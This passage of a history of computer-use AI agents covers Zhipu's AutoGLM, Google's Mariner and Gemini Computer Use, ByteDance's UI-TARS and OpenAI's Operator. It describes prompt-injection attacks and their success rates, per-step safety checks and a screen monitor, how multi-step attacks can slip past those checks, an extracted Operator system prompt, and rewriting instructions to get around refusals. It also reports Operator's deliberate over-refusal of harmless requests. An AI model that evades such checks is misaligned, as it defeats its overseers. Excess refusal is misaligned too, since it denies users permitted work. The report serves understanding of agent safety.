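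This is much less convenient than an app because the user has to turn on debugging mode, connect the phone to a computer and have somewhere to run the model. For users with nowhere to run it, Zhipu offered a hosted version, which its documentation page *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual* described as free for a limited time. The hosted version supports English and Chinese but works only with Android phones.

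In 2026 Zhipu put more of its effort into a different kind of desktop agent. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches AutoClaw for one-click local AI deployment to rival tech giants* (2026) reported the March launch of AutoClaw, which installs OpenClaw, an existing AI agent, on a Mac or Windows computer with one click. It comes with more than 50 ready-made skills. A related subscription, the Claw Plan, gained 400,000 subscribers in 20 days, according to Zhipu AI's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*.

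AutoGLM remained available, and besides the original Qingyan plugin, Zhipu now had a separate browser extension under the AutoGLM name, which it updated on 14 April 2026. The *AutoGLM* page on the Chrome Web Store showed 200,000 users and an average rating of 2.6 out of 5 from only five ratings.

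## Google's tester-only Project Mariner and its later developer model

On 11 December 2024, seven weeks after Anthropic's beta, Google introduced Project Mariner, a browser agent available only to its trusted testers. Google called it an early research prototype. It ran on Gemini 2.0, a generation of language models Google launched the same day. Some copies of the announcement are dated 12 December, probably because of time zones, since Albergotti's report on the demonstration appeared on the afternoon of the 11th, US Eastern time. Google released a related model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, to developers on 7 October 2025.

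### How Mariner worked

Mariner used Chrome's side panel, according to 9to5Google's *Google details Gemini 2.0 Project Astra capabilities, ‘Mariner’ browser agent*. The tester gave it a request, and the agent typed, scrolled and clicked in the web page. Google demonstrated it on a shopping task and a job for a small business. An early version, then called Jarvis, had briefly appeared in the Chrome Web Store the month before.

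Mariner read both the page's code and its image, but Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu do not explain how the model combined the two.

Mariner could act only in the active tab, the one the tester was viewing. Google presented this as a way to keep people in control, because testers could watch each click and step in. The drawback was that testers could not switch to another page and leave the agent working in the background. Mariner asked for a final confirmation before purchases and certain other sensitive actions.

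Mariner worked in the tester's own browser, so prompt injection was a serious risk, as it later was for Anthropic's Chrome extension. Google was training the model to prioritize the user's instructions over instructions hidden in emails, documents or websites, but said this work was still in progress. The announcement gives no figures for how often attacks succeeded.

Google's demonstration video showed how slow the agent was. Google's Jaclyn Konzelmann asked Mariner to find the contact details of four outdoor companies, which took close to 12 minutes, according to Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*. She also worded the request with unusual care, telling the agent to "memorize" and "remember" parts of it. Engadget concluded that Google had more work to do before the software was ready for the public. Google admitted that Mariner was slow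 and sometimes inaccurate, but expected its speed and accuracy to improve quickly.

Albergotti, who saw Mariner at Google's headquarters, was more impressed. He thought it could at least attempt almost any web interface, and suggested using it for chores such as searching government websites or dealing with school forms.

### Whether an invited trial is a release

Google released a computer-use agent about six weeks before ByteDance and OpenAI did, if an invited trial counts as a release. Otherwise, both companies released theirs before Google.

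Google can reasonably count Mariner as a release, not just a demonstration, because testers began using it in their own browsers on the day it was announced. Google said it was taking a gradual approach because agents raise new safety questions, and that it would use what it learned from testers to make the prototypes more widely available. An agent that can spend money and read email may do less damage if its first users are few and know they are testing it. The AI Agent Index also included Mariner, although it took some details, such as the agent's memory and visible reasoning steps, from Google's demonstration.

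Only testers could use Mariner on 11 December, and Albergotti warned that general availability might be some way off. Outsiders could not check Google's claims about the agent, and Engadget had to judge its speed from Google's video. By contrast, Willison had Claude's computer use running on launch day, and a South China Morning Post reporter was using AutoGLM to order coffee within three days of its release.

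Google's wording also supports the stricter view. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu opened their post by saying that Google was "releasing" Gemini 2.0 Flash, which developers could use that day, but "showcasing prototypes" of its agents. They wrote about making the agents more widely available "in products in the future".

Google began an invited trial of Project Mariner on 11 December 2024 but did not release it to the public at that time. Even if invited trials count as releases, Google was not first. Anthropic's beta was already open to any developer, and Zhipu had started its own invited phone trial in October.

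### The first paying subscribers

Google opened Mariner to paying customers on 20 May 2025 through a new subscription, Google AI Ultra. On the page introducing the plan, Google still called Mariner a research prototype, but said it could now handle up to ten tasks at once, including research, bookings and purchases, from a single dashboard. 9to5Google (2025) confirmed that Ultra was the way to get Mariner.

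From then on Mariner was a research preview, because customers could buy access without Google choosing them individually. Headlines presented this as the real opening. Android Authority's *You can finally try Google's AI tool that controls your Chrome browser* (2025) reported that anyone could try it immediately with the new subscription.

Google began offering Ultra subscribers access to Mariner on 20 May, but some apparently had to wait longer. The news site TestingCatalog reported on 9 June, almost three weeks after the announcement, that Mariner was reaching Ultra subscribers.

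"Anyone" was also too broad, since Google's help page for the plan still listed Mariner as "early access, US only" almost a year later. Operator had launched in January on much the same terms, available to US subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive plan. Customers could first pay for Mariner nearly four months after they could first pay for Operator.

Letting the agent run ten tasks at once was a major design change. An agent confined to the user's active tab can do only one task at a time, so Google must have dropped that restriction. Users no longer had to watch a 12-minute search, but they also could not watch ten tasks as closely as one, which made the confirmation before a purchase more important.

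Google kept using Mariner for research after it began charging users for the product. Google's *How to use Project Mariner* explained how users could choose which types of data to include in model training. They could also open the log of a finished task and rate the result. Google warned them not to put sensitive or personal information in their feedback.

### Gemini 2.5 Computer Use

Google had said in May that developers would get broader access that summer, according to Android Authority. That access came on 7 October 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in public preview. Developers could call the model, a specialised version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, through Google AI Studio (Google's site for building with Gemini) or Vertex AI (its cloud service). They no longer needed an invitation, although Google had first tested the model with a smaller group in an early access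 programme.

As with Anthropic's beta a year earlier, developers had to provide the browser and the loop that ran the agent. People who only wanted to see the model work could try a demonstration hosted by the company Browserbase, as 9to5Google's *‘Gemini 2.5 Computer Use’ model enters preview with strong web, Android performance* noted.

Google's *Penggunaan Komputer*, the Indonesian edition of its developer guide, illustrates the loop with a request for the three cheapest highly rated fridges that have a touchscreen and two doors, hold about 25 cubic feet and cost less than $4,000.

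The developer's program sends the model this request and a screenshot of the browser. In later rounds, the program also sends the recent actions as a record of what has been tried. The model returns a sentence explaining that it will type the query into the search bar, followed by a function call, a structured message that names an action and gives the values it needs. In the example, the action is to type text at x = 371, y = 470 and press Enter.

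Those numbers are not pixels. The model places every point on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, whatever the size of the screenshot, and the program converts it. On the 1,440 by 900 screen that Google recommends, the calculation is:

- horizontal position: 371 ÷ 1,000 × 1,440 = 534 pixels from the left
- vertical position: 470 ÷ 1,000 × 900 = 423 pixels from the top.

Google's grid avoids the resizing errors that Claude's pixel coordinates could cause, because a horizontal coordinate of 371 marks the same fraction of the width at any size. The model can still pick the wrong place. The grid's loss of precision is negligible because each step is less than 1.5 pixels wide on the recommended screen.

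The program clicks on the search bar, deletes any text in it, types the query and presses Enter. It waits for the page to load, takes another screenshot and sends it to the model with the current web address. The model then chooses its next action based on the search results.

Google combined clicking a field, clearing it, typing and pressing Enter into one action. This saves several rounds on a search page. On a longer form, pressing Enter after the first field might submit it too early, so the model has to turn off the Enter step.

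The other actions include scrolling, dragging, hovering over a menu, going back a page and opening a web address. Developers could forbid any of them or add their own. In one of Google's examples, the developer lets the same model operate an Android phone by removing most of the browser actions and adding functions for opening an app, holding a finger on the screen and returning to the home screen. The developer has to write the code that carries out each new action.

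In one of Google's demonstrations, a user asked the agent to sort a messy board of sticky notes into the right categories. This involved dragging, which Anthropic had listed in October 2024 among the actions Claude could not yet attempt. In another demonstration, the agent had to collect the details of pets living in California from one website, enter them in a spa's customer records on another and book a follow-up appointment. Google showed both videos at three times real speed.

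Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was still narrower in scope than Anthropic's 2024 beta. Most of its built-in actions were designed for a browser. Developers could also send it desktop screenshots, but Google warned that it had not yet optimised the model for controlling desktop operating systems.

### The check before each action

Google trained the model to resist misuse, unexpected behaviour and prompt injection. It also added a separate safety service that checked each action the model proposed before the developer's program carried it out.

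If the model proposes clicking "accept" on a cookie banner, the safety service can label the action as requiring confirmation. The program is then supposed to show the user the proposed action and wait for an answer. It may click only if the user agrees. If the user refuses, it can either report the refusal to the model or end the task. An action with no label, or one marked as allowed, can go ahead immediately.

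Developers could also write their own rules for the model, such as requiring it to refuse certain high-stakes actions or ask the user before taking them. Google's examples of risky actions included getting around CAPTCHAs, compromising a system's security and controlling medical devices.

A per-step check can catch a dangerous click even when the model has followed a malicious instruction. But it examines each action separately, and an attack may consist of steps that each look harmless. In Mariner, Google controlled the software that asked users to confirm a purchase. With the developer model, Google could require a confirmation, but developers had to write the code that paused the agent and asked for it. Google therefore told developers to run the agent on an isolated machine or in a browser profile with limited permissions, and to test their systems thoroughly before launch.

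### The link between the two

Mariner was an agent that people could use directly, while Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was a model that programmers could use to build agents. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that versions of the model were already running Mariner, some Google Search features and an app-testing tool. Google teams were also using the model to test user interfaces.

The December 2024 prototype of Mariner ran on Gemini 2.0, so Google must have replaced the model at some point, but it did not say when. The October 2025 release is therefore not evidence that developers received the system the first testers had used, or that the newer model existed in 2024.

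Mariner's inputs may also have changed. The original Mariner read the page's code, whereas the standard loop for the developer model supplied only a screenshot and the web address. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) described Mariner as relying on screenshots and visual recognition. That would fit a switch to the newer model, but Google did not say whether Mariner had stopped reading page elements.

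Google first offered its agent to testers as a browser extension, then sold access to subscribers, and released the model to developers last. Anthropic went in the opposite order, starting with developers and beginning to test a browser extension with subscribers ten months later.

### Both products in 2026

Google shut down Project Mariner on 4 May 2026, less than a year after the first subscribers got it. Google gave no warning, according to a PC Mag report reprinted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Three days earlier, Google's help page still listed Mariner among the benefits of AI Ultra.

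The notice on Mariner's page said that "its technology voyaged to other Google products" and directed users to Gemini Agent. The Verge's *Google shuts down Project Mariner* (2026) reported that Google had been adding Mariner's features to Gemini Agent and other tools over the previous year. The AI Ultra plan already included a separate "auto browse" feature in Chrome. In August, Google's assistant Gemini Spark also became able to browse through Chrome, using people's logged-in accounts and saved passwords (Bonk, *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities*, 2026).

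Google also withdrew Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The model shut down on 28 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, which tracks changes to Google's documentation. By then, Google had built computer use into its general models, so developers no longer needed a special one. Google's release notes for the Gemini API record the first three steps in this table:

| Date | Models that developers could use | Form of access |
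|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Public preview |
| 29 January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Preview |
| 24 June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Public preview |
| 30 October 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon | General availability of the tool |

Google's June version, announced in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026), was the first for which the release notes mention desktop environments. It came 20 months after Anthropic's beta and had built-in support for phones, so developers no longer had to write their own phone actions. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer* that developers had previously needed the dedicated 2.5 model, but the two Gemini 3 models had supported the tool since January.

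Google also added prompt injection detection in June. Developers have to turn it on themselves, according to Tech Dev Notes, so an agent may not have it.

Digital Matters' *Gemini Computer Use Is Generally Available* (2026) is the source for the October date and list of models. The computer-use tool has left preview, but Gemini 3 Flash is still a preview model. Each action now comes with a short description of its purpose, which developers can log. Google does not charge separately for computer use, but every screenshot adds to the cost of using the model. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheap option that Digital Matters recommends, will double on 1 January 2027.

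## ByteDance's UI-TARS and the release of open weights

On 21 January 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released UI-TARS, an agent that operates desktops, browsers and phones using only screenshots. Anyone could download its weights and run it without an account or an invitation. OpenAI launched Operator two days later.

### What ByteDance published, and when

ByteDance released a research paper, a code repository, a desktop application and the weights of five models over several days. It created the code repository on 19 January, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that catalogues open-source software, but the repository may have been private at first. By the early hours of 21 January, Ecosyste.ms had recorded both the code repository and the one for the desktop application, so both were public by then. The paper dates from the same day.

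ByteDance uploaded the smallest model, *UI-TARS-2B-SFT*, to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, around 20 January, according to its file list. On 22 January the user philschmid, in a post titled *Why did the model got removed?*, shared a screenshot of the largest model's page without its weights, and ByteDance replied that it was still uploading them. It is therefore unclear whether people could download ByteDance's largest and strongest model before Operator launched, although the release as a whole came before Operator.

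All five models were on ByteDance's Hugging Face page by early February, in sizes of 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter version had the most downloads, about 18,200, more than twice as many as any 72-billion-parameter version. ByteDance released the models and the desktop application under the Apache 2.0 licence.

### One model or several

Many developers at the time built agents as frameworks around another company's model. For example, GPT-4o might plan the task while a separate grounding model found the buttons, with prompts and scripts connecting the two. Such a system is quick to build, and its developer can swap in a better planner when one comes out.

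Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, argued for training a single model to read the screen, plan and choose coordinates. They wrote that people have to rewrite a framework's prompts and scripts when tasks or interfaces change, and that an error in one part can derail the rest. A framework also rarely learns from its own experience, because its developer usually cannot retrain the commercial model at its centre. But a single model needs recordings of whole tasks, which are scarce. Zhipu had split AutoGLM into a planner and a grounder partly because training data for a grounder is much easier to collect.

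The single model generally scored higher than the frameworks, but not in every case. On OSWorld, the largest UI-TARS model completed 22.7% of tasks with a budget of 15 steps, ahead of both Claude's published score and the 17.0% completed by the best framework in Qin and colleagues' comparison. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, it completed 46.6%, about two tasks more than the best framework, which completed 44.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version completed only 33.0%.

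Some of the improvement may also have come from the training data rather than from using one model. ByteDance had trained UI-TARS on a large amount of screen data, whereas GPT-4o was a general-purpose model.

### Teaching the model to read and act

Qin and colleagues started with Qwen-2-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that accept images and text. They trained these models further on about 50 billion tokens. ByteDance itself benefited from open weights, since it could not have retrained the models if Alibaba had offered them only through an API.

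UI-TARS first had to learn to read screens. A screenshot can contain hundreds of elements, including icons only 10 pixels wide. The researchers collected screenshots from websites, apps and operating systems, along with the type, position and text of each element. They trained the model to describe individual elements, caption whole screens, answer questions about them, and identify what had changed between two successive screenshots. An agent needs this last skill to tell whether a click did anything.

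The element data served only to produce training examples, since UI-TARS works from screenshots alone when it carries out a task.

For grounding, the researchers trained the model to take a description such as "red button in the top-right corner labeled Submit" and output the centre of the button. UI-TARS gives positions on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, as Google's developer model did nine months later.

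The researchers then defined one set of actions for all devices. A mouse click and a tap on a phone are both "click", and dragging, scrolling and typing also have the same names everywhere. Desktops have a few extra actions, such as right-clicking and keyboard shortcuts, and phones have others, such as a long press and the Home button. Another action lets the model ask the user to step in, for instance to log in.

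With shared actions, the model could apply what it learned on one device to another. This was useful because public recordings of multi-step tasks were unevenly distributed across devices. Qin and colleagues found about 145,000 for phones and 6,400 for the web, but none for desktops. ByteDance had its own annotators record tasks on PCs, averaging 14.9 steps each, but did not disclose how many it collected.

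### Reasoning before each action

Recordings show what a person clicked but not why. To teach the model some of the reasoning behind these actions, the researchers gathered about six million illustrated software tutorials from two public datasets. They also added a written "thought" to each step of the recorded tasks so that the model would learn to reason before acting.

ByteDance's researchers began by showing a model the correct action, taken from a person's recorded work, and asking it to write the thought that led there. But a model can make up a plausible reason for an action it already knows. So the researchers also had an early version of UI-TARS produce several thoughts and actions without seeing the correct one. They kept a thought only if it led to the action the person had taken.

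The benefit of reasoning before acting depended on how familiar the task was. On three benchmarks that resembled its training data, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with reasoning than without it when it had only one attempt at each step. Qin and colleagues suggest that the reasoning can mislead the model, for example by referring to something that isn't on the screen. On AndroidWorld, for which the model had no training data, reasoning helped considerably.

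### Learning to recover from errors

ByteDance's recordings, like Zhipu's, contained few mistakes for a model to learn from, so the company ran UI-TARS on hundreds of virtual PCs to collect the model's own mistakes.

In each round, the researchers recorded the agent attempting a large set of tasks. They used simple rules to remove recordings with obvious faults, such as repeated clicks that changed nothing. They then had a model score the rest and discarded those with low scores. People checked some of the remaining recordings, found the step where the agent went wrong and kept only the part before it. The researchers retrained the agent on the filtered recordings and used the new version to collect the next batch.

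Annotators also corrected the agent's mistakes so that the model could learn from them. Suppose the agent tries to bookmark a web page but clicks the close button instead. An annotator first marks that click as wrong and supplies the correct click on the bookmark button, which helps the model avoid the error. To help it recover from such errors, the annotator then writes a second correction that starts after the mistake, in which the agent reopens the page and tries again.

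Each correction gives a good action and a bad one for the same situation. Qin and colleagues trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the good action more likely relative to the bad one. For one pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × log[p(good) / p₀(good)] − β × log[p(bad) / p₀(bad)])

Here p is the probability the model now gives an action, and p₀ is the probability it gave that action before this phase. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its earlier version. If training doubles the probability of the bookmark click and halves that of the close-button click, the expression inside σ rises from 0 to β × log 4, and the loss falls.

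This was the last of three training phases. The researchers first trained on all the data except the corrections, then on a smaller selection of the best material, which included some corrections. Models with names ending in "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) stopped there, while those with names ending in "DPO" also went through the final phase. On OSWorld with 15 steps, DPO raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 18.8% to 22.7%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's only from 17.7% to 18.7%.

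### What open weights give the user

Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* distinguishes open weights from full open source, where a developer usually also publishes the training data, complete source code and training process. ByteDance called UI-TARS open source, but it falls between the two. The UI-TARS paper explains the training in detail, but outsiders could not repeat it exactly without ByteDance's own recordings.

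As with Zhipu's Open-AutoGLM, the clearest advantage is privacy. A business that runs UI-TARS on its own machines can keep screenshots of emails, customer records or bank balances on site. ByteDance recommended rented cloud servers for a quick start, but using them removes much of that benefit.

Users can also train the model further. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trained an open-weight Qwen model on examples of recovering from errors in long computer tasks, then compared it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, which were available only through an API.

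Finally, open weights let people keep a model after a hosting company drops it. The *UI-TARS 72B* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, shows that no provider there has offered the model since 23 October 2025. But people could still download the weights of ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-72B-SFT* in July 2026. When Google shut down Gemini 2.5 Computer Use that month, its users had no copy to run themselves.

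The same independence makes misuse harder to prevent. Anthropic could monitor how developers used Claude and build classifiers to detect abuse, but ByteDance cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers or take back copies they have already downloaded.

### What it takes to run one

ByteDance advised running the 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor and the 72-billion-parameter model on four. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the larger model's weights alone take up 144 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary PC's graphics card can hold.

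Compression can reduce this, but it can also worsen performance. ByteDance had offered a compressed version of UI-TARS, then warned that it could not guarantee that version's performance and told people to use the full model.

The user also had to start a program that serves the model and choose the right instructions for a phone or a computer. ByteDance's desktop application handled the screenshots and clicks, but it needed a running model to connect to. The release was therefore most useful to programmers, researchers and companies with suitable hardware.

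### Zhipu's earlier release of CogAgent-9B

Zhipu published CogAgent-9B, the model in its GLM-PC desktop agent, about a month before UI-TARS came out, so UI-TARS was not the first computer-use model with open weights. The model's full name, CogAgent-9B-20241220, and Zhipu's description of it on Hugging Face both include the date 20 December 2024. Qin and colleagues at ByteDance included CogAgent-9B in their own comparison, where it completed 8.1% of OSWorld tasks.

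Like UI-TARS, CogAgent-9B was a single model that worked from screenshots. It could choose actions on Windows, macOS and Android. In an example from Zhipu's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, a Mac user asks it to mark all emails as read. The model replies with a short description of the next step and a command to click inside a box around the "Mark all as read" button. It could also label each action as ordinary or sensitive, so that a program could check with the user before a sensitive one.

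Zhipu's online demonstration only displayed the actions that the model proposed. To have it operate a computer, people had to run it themselves, for which Zhipu supplied an example application. The two releases compare as follows:

| | CogAgent-9B | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | December 2024 | January 2025 |
| Starting model | Zhipu's GLM-4V-9B | Alibaba's Qwen-2-VL |
| Sizes | One | Three, in five versions |
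| Licence for the weights | Zhipu's own model licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Licence for the code | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Software for running it as an agent | Example application | Desktop application |
| Recommended hardware | At least 29 GB of graphics memory | One graphics processor for 7B, four for 72B |

Although the model's name includes "9B", Zhipu AI's Hugging Face page lists the download at 13.9 billion parameters, which helps explain why it needed so much memory. Zhipu offered compressed modes that needed as little as 8 GB, but advised against the smallest because performance dropped significantly.

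CogAgent's users had to follow Zhipu's separate licence terms, which matters under a strict definition of "open". ByteDance offered a more permissive licence and more models, but Zhipu was first to let people download and run a computer-use model. Zhipu dates its first open agent even earlier, to the original CogAgent of December 2023.

### UI-TARS-1.5: the 7-billion model only

ByteDance released less of its next model. In a post dated 17 April 2025, ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's AI research group, announced the "open-source availability of UI-TARS-1.5" without mentioning a size. According to the code repository's entry for the previous day, ByteDance had released the weights of UI-TARS-1.5-7B. A larger version was better at games, according to *UI-TARS-1.5-7B* (2025), a hosting company's page, but ByteDance did not announce a download for it. Readers of the April post could easily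 have assumed that the model they could download had produced all the published scores.

The main technical change in version 1.5 was more reinforcement learning. ByteDance also tested it on 14 browser games, allowing up to 1,000 steps in each, and on Minecraft. The company described this version as a preview of UI-TARS-2.

On 12 June 2025 ByteDance released version 0.2.0 of its desktop application, which added free agents that worked on a remote computer or in a remote browser, according to Ecosyste.ms. These agents were easier to use because users did not have to set up a machine for them, but they did not operate the user's own computer. On 25 June ByteDance released a beta of Agent TARS, which combines screen control with other software tools.

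### UI-TARS-2: a report and a demonstration

ByteDance announced the "release" of UI-TARS-2 on 4 September 2025 in the later version of its repository page, *UI TARS*, and directed readers to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). The report links to a demonstration and to ByteDance's existing code, but ByteDance does not appear to have released the model's weights.

| Model | Date | Weights released | Weights not released |
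|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | January 2025 | 2B, 7B and 72B | None |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | April 2025 | 7B | The larger model |
| UI-TARS-2 | September 2025 | None | The whole model |

By then, ByteDance had stopped building on Alibaba's models. It trained UI-TARS-2 from its own Seed-thinking-1.6, which has 230 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them at a time. That saves computation, but running the model still takes enough memory to hold all 230 billion, so few people could have run it at home even if they had the weights.

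UI-TARS-2 was also no longer restricted to the screen. It could type system commands, work directly with files and call other software. On the English version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it answered 29.6% of questions with these tools and 7.0% with the screen alone.

ByteDance also changed how it collected reasoning. In a pilot study, adding thoughts to finished recordings didn't work because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. The company instead installed recording software on annotators' own computers and had them think aloud as they worked. Some were experts, and others were beginners who had to figure out unfamiliar tasks. In a separate exercise, annotators watched the agent live and could replace its next action with a better one.

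ByteDance used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of the model for different kinds of work, such as browsing and games, then merged them by taking a weighted average of their parameters. This works because all the versions started from the same model and so remain fairly similar. The merged model did almost as well in each area as the best specialized version, and it reached 47.5% on OSWorld.

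A reader asked on the Hugging Face page for the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* whether the model would be open source. As of July 2026, no one had replied there.

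## OpenAI's Operator for paying subscribers

OpenAI's Operator required less setup than any of the agents released before it. It opened on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, who could go to a website, type a request and watch the agent carry it out in a browser running on OpenAI's machines. They didn't need to write code, have a graphics processor or install a browser extension.

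Operator's site went live as soon as OpenAI's launch livestream ended. It looked much like ChatGPT, with a box for the request and a list of sample tasks. Users could save frequent requests, such as restocking groceries, and give standing instructions for particular websites, such as their preferred airlines on Booking.com. They could also run several tasks at once, which Google's Mariner could not do until May. OpenAI was working with DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, Uber and other companies, and with the City of Stockton, which wanted to make it easier to enrol in city services.

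### The Computer-Using Agent model

Operator runs on an OpenAI model called Computer-Using Agent (CUA). It combines the vision of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. CUA uses only screenshots to read the screen and acts through a virtual mouse and keyboard.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for the release, describes two kinds of training. Supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of the right answer, taught CUA to read a screen and click accurately. Some examples came from human trainers who demonstrated tasks on a computer. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to reason, correct its errors and adapt to unexpected events. Zhipu had trained AutoGLM in roughly the same order. Zhipu and ByteDance both published far more about their methods than OpenAI did.

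Operator worked only from pictures of the screen, which hurt its performance when OpenAI tested whether it could help with dangerous work. In one test, it had to find a virus's published genome and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but got the letters wrong every time. It had the same trouble with Bitcoin addresses and passwords for software services, because it almost always retyped them from the screen instead of copying and pasting. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. OpenAI concluded that Operator added no serious new risk in these areas, partly because it performed so poorly in the tests.

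### Booking a table

In the launch demonstration, which Skift described, the user asked for a table for two at the restaurant Beretta at 7 pm that night. Operator searched for Beretta on OpenTable and narrowed the search to San Francisco, the user's default location. It listed each action for the user as it went.

There was no table at seven, so Operator asked whether the user wanted the closest time, 7:45. The user agreed, and Operator prepared the reservation, then presented the details for the user to confirm.

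That last stop followed a rule in Operator's standing instructions. Johann Rehberger, who had earlier tricked Claude into downloading a malicious file, obtained a copy of them, and *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes extracts. OpenAI told the agent to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion, an appointment or a message, and not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart.

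Operator handed the remote browser to the user for logins and payment details. OpenAI said that it did not collect this information or take screenshots while the user was in control. Users had to trust the company on this, because they were still typing their passwords into a browser on OpenAI's machine. They could also take over at any other time, for instance if the agent was choosing the wrong restaurant.

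Operator had a further restriction, called watch mode, on email and financial sites. It paused if the user became inactive or went to another page, so people could not leave it unattended on those sites.

### How often it went wrong

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 requests resembling those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. OpenAI counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious:

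- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases of labels removed from emails in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. On a separate set of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. Even when the model asks, a confirmation helps only if the user notices the problem, and a wrong date in a reminder is easy to miss.

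OpenAI also published the results of a few requests that it had given Operator ten times each, chosen to show what the agent was good and bad at:

| Task | Successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Enter a seven-item shopping list in the to-do app Todoist | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of popular songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Find a deal on a particular soda at Target | 9 |
| Find a London concert hall, with hints on using the site | 8 |
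| Find the same concert hall without the hints | 3 |
| Find a Seattle townhouse that meets several conditions | 3 |
| Type and format a short text in an online editor | 4 |

The two concert hall requests differed very little. The more successful one gave the hours as "from 9 am to 12 am" instead of asking for the entire day from 9 am, and suggested looking in the site's filters section. Few users would have known that these details mattered so much. Operator also had trouble with slideshows, calendars, and any interface that rarely appeared in its training.

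### Refusals and prompt injection

OpenAI designed Operator to refuse some high-risk tasks, including banking transactions, stock trades and decisions on job applications. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 94% of these requests and 97% of requests for illegal activities such as buying illicit goods. OpenAI also blocked many gambling sites, adult sites, and drug and gun retailers.

The agent was too cautious in other cases. On OpenAI's standard test for needless refusals, where a higher score means fewer harmless requests refused, Operator scored 55% and GPT-4o 90%. OpenAI said it had deliberately tuned the first release to be this cautious.

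To test for prompt injection, OpenAI collected 31 situations in which a web page or email had fooled an older version of the model. The model fell for 62% of them without defences and 47% with written warnings alone. The final model fell for 23%. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining cases by hand and considered only one a real concern.

OpenAI also used a separate model to watch the screen and pause the task if it detected a possible attack. This monitor caught all but one of 77 attempts from earlier testing, including the one that worried OpenAI's reviewers. It raised a false alarm on about one in 300 ordinary screens. The monitor had previously detected only 79% of attacks, but OpenAI raised that to 99% in a single day after outside testers or staff found new attacks.

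The outside testers came from 20 countries. OpenAI advised them to avoid requests that could do real harm, and acknowledged that their findings might therefore understate the worst risks. It gave this as a reason for starting with a small group of users whom it could monitor closely.

### A browser product with a desktop model

Operator let people use CUA only in a browser, though CUA could operate more than that. It had been tested on a macOS desktop and on OSWorld, where OpenAI reported a score of 38.1%.

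OpenAI released a browser agent in January. It wrote that it was "releasing CUA through a research preview of Operator", and every Operator user was running the CUA model, but they could use only the abilities that Operator exposed. OpenAI announced the model's desktop capability, reported a test score for it and demonstrated it in videos, but did not give users a way to control a desktop with it.

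This still makes 23 January the right date under the broad definition of a computer-use agent, which includes browsers. For anyone who counts only desktop control, OpenAI's date is 11 March 2025, when OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) introduced CUA in the company's API. (One sentence in that post seems to put Operator's launch in the previous year. It had launched less than seven weeks earlier.)

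OpenAI opened the March release only to selected developers in its usage tiers 3 to 5, whereas anyone with an account could use Anthropic's October 2024 beta. Otherwise, the two releases worked in much the same way. OpenAI supplied a sample application and charged $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. One early customer, Unify, used the model to check online maps for signs that a business had opened new premises, because it could not get that information through an API.

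OpenAI warned that the model was "not yet highly reliable" on operating systems and recommended human supervision there. In an addition to the system card, OpenAI listed other risks that Operator's subscribers had not faced. Developers could rewrite the model's standing instructions, which made it easier to get around its refusals. A successful prompt injection could also do more damage on a developer's own computer than in a browser that OpenAI hosted.

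### Wider access and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI expanded Operator to more countries long before it offered it on cheaper plans:

| Date | Product | New users |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | Pro subscribers in the United States |
| 21 February 2025 | Operator | Pro subscribers in most other countries with ChatGPT, but not the EU |
| 13 March 2025 | Operator | Pro subscribers in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland |
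| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Pro subscribers, with Plus and Team to follow |
| 8 August 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Enterprise and Edu customers |

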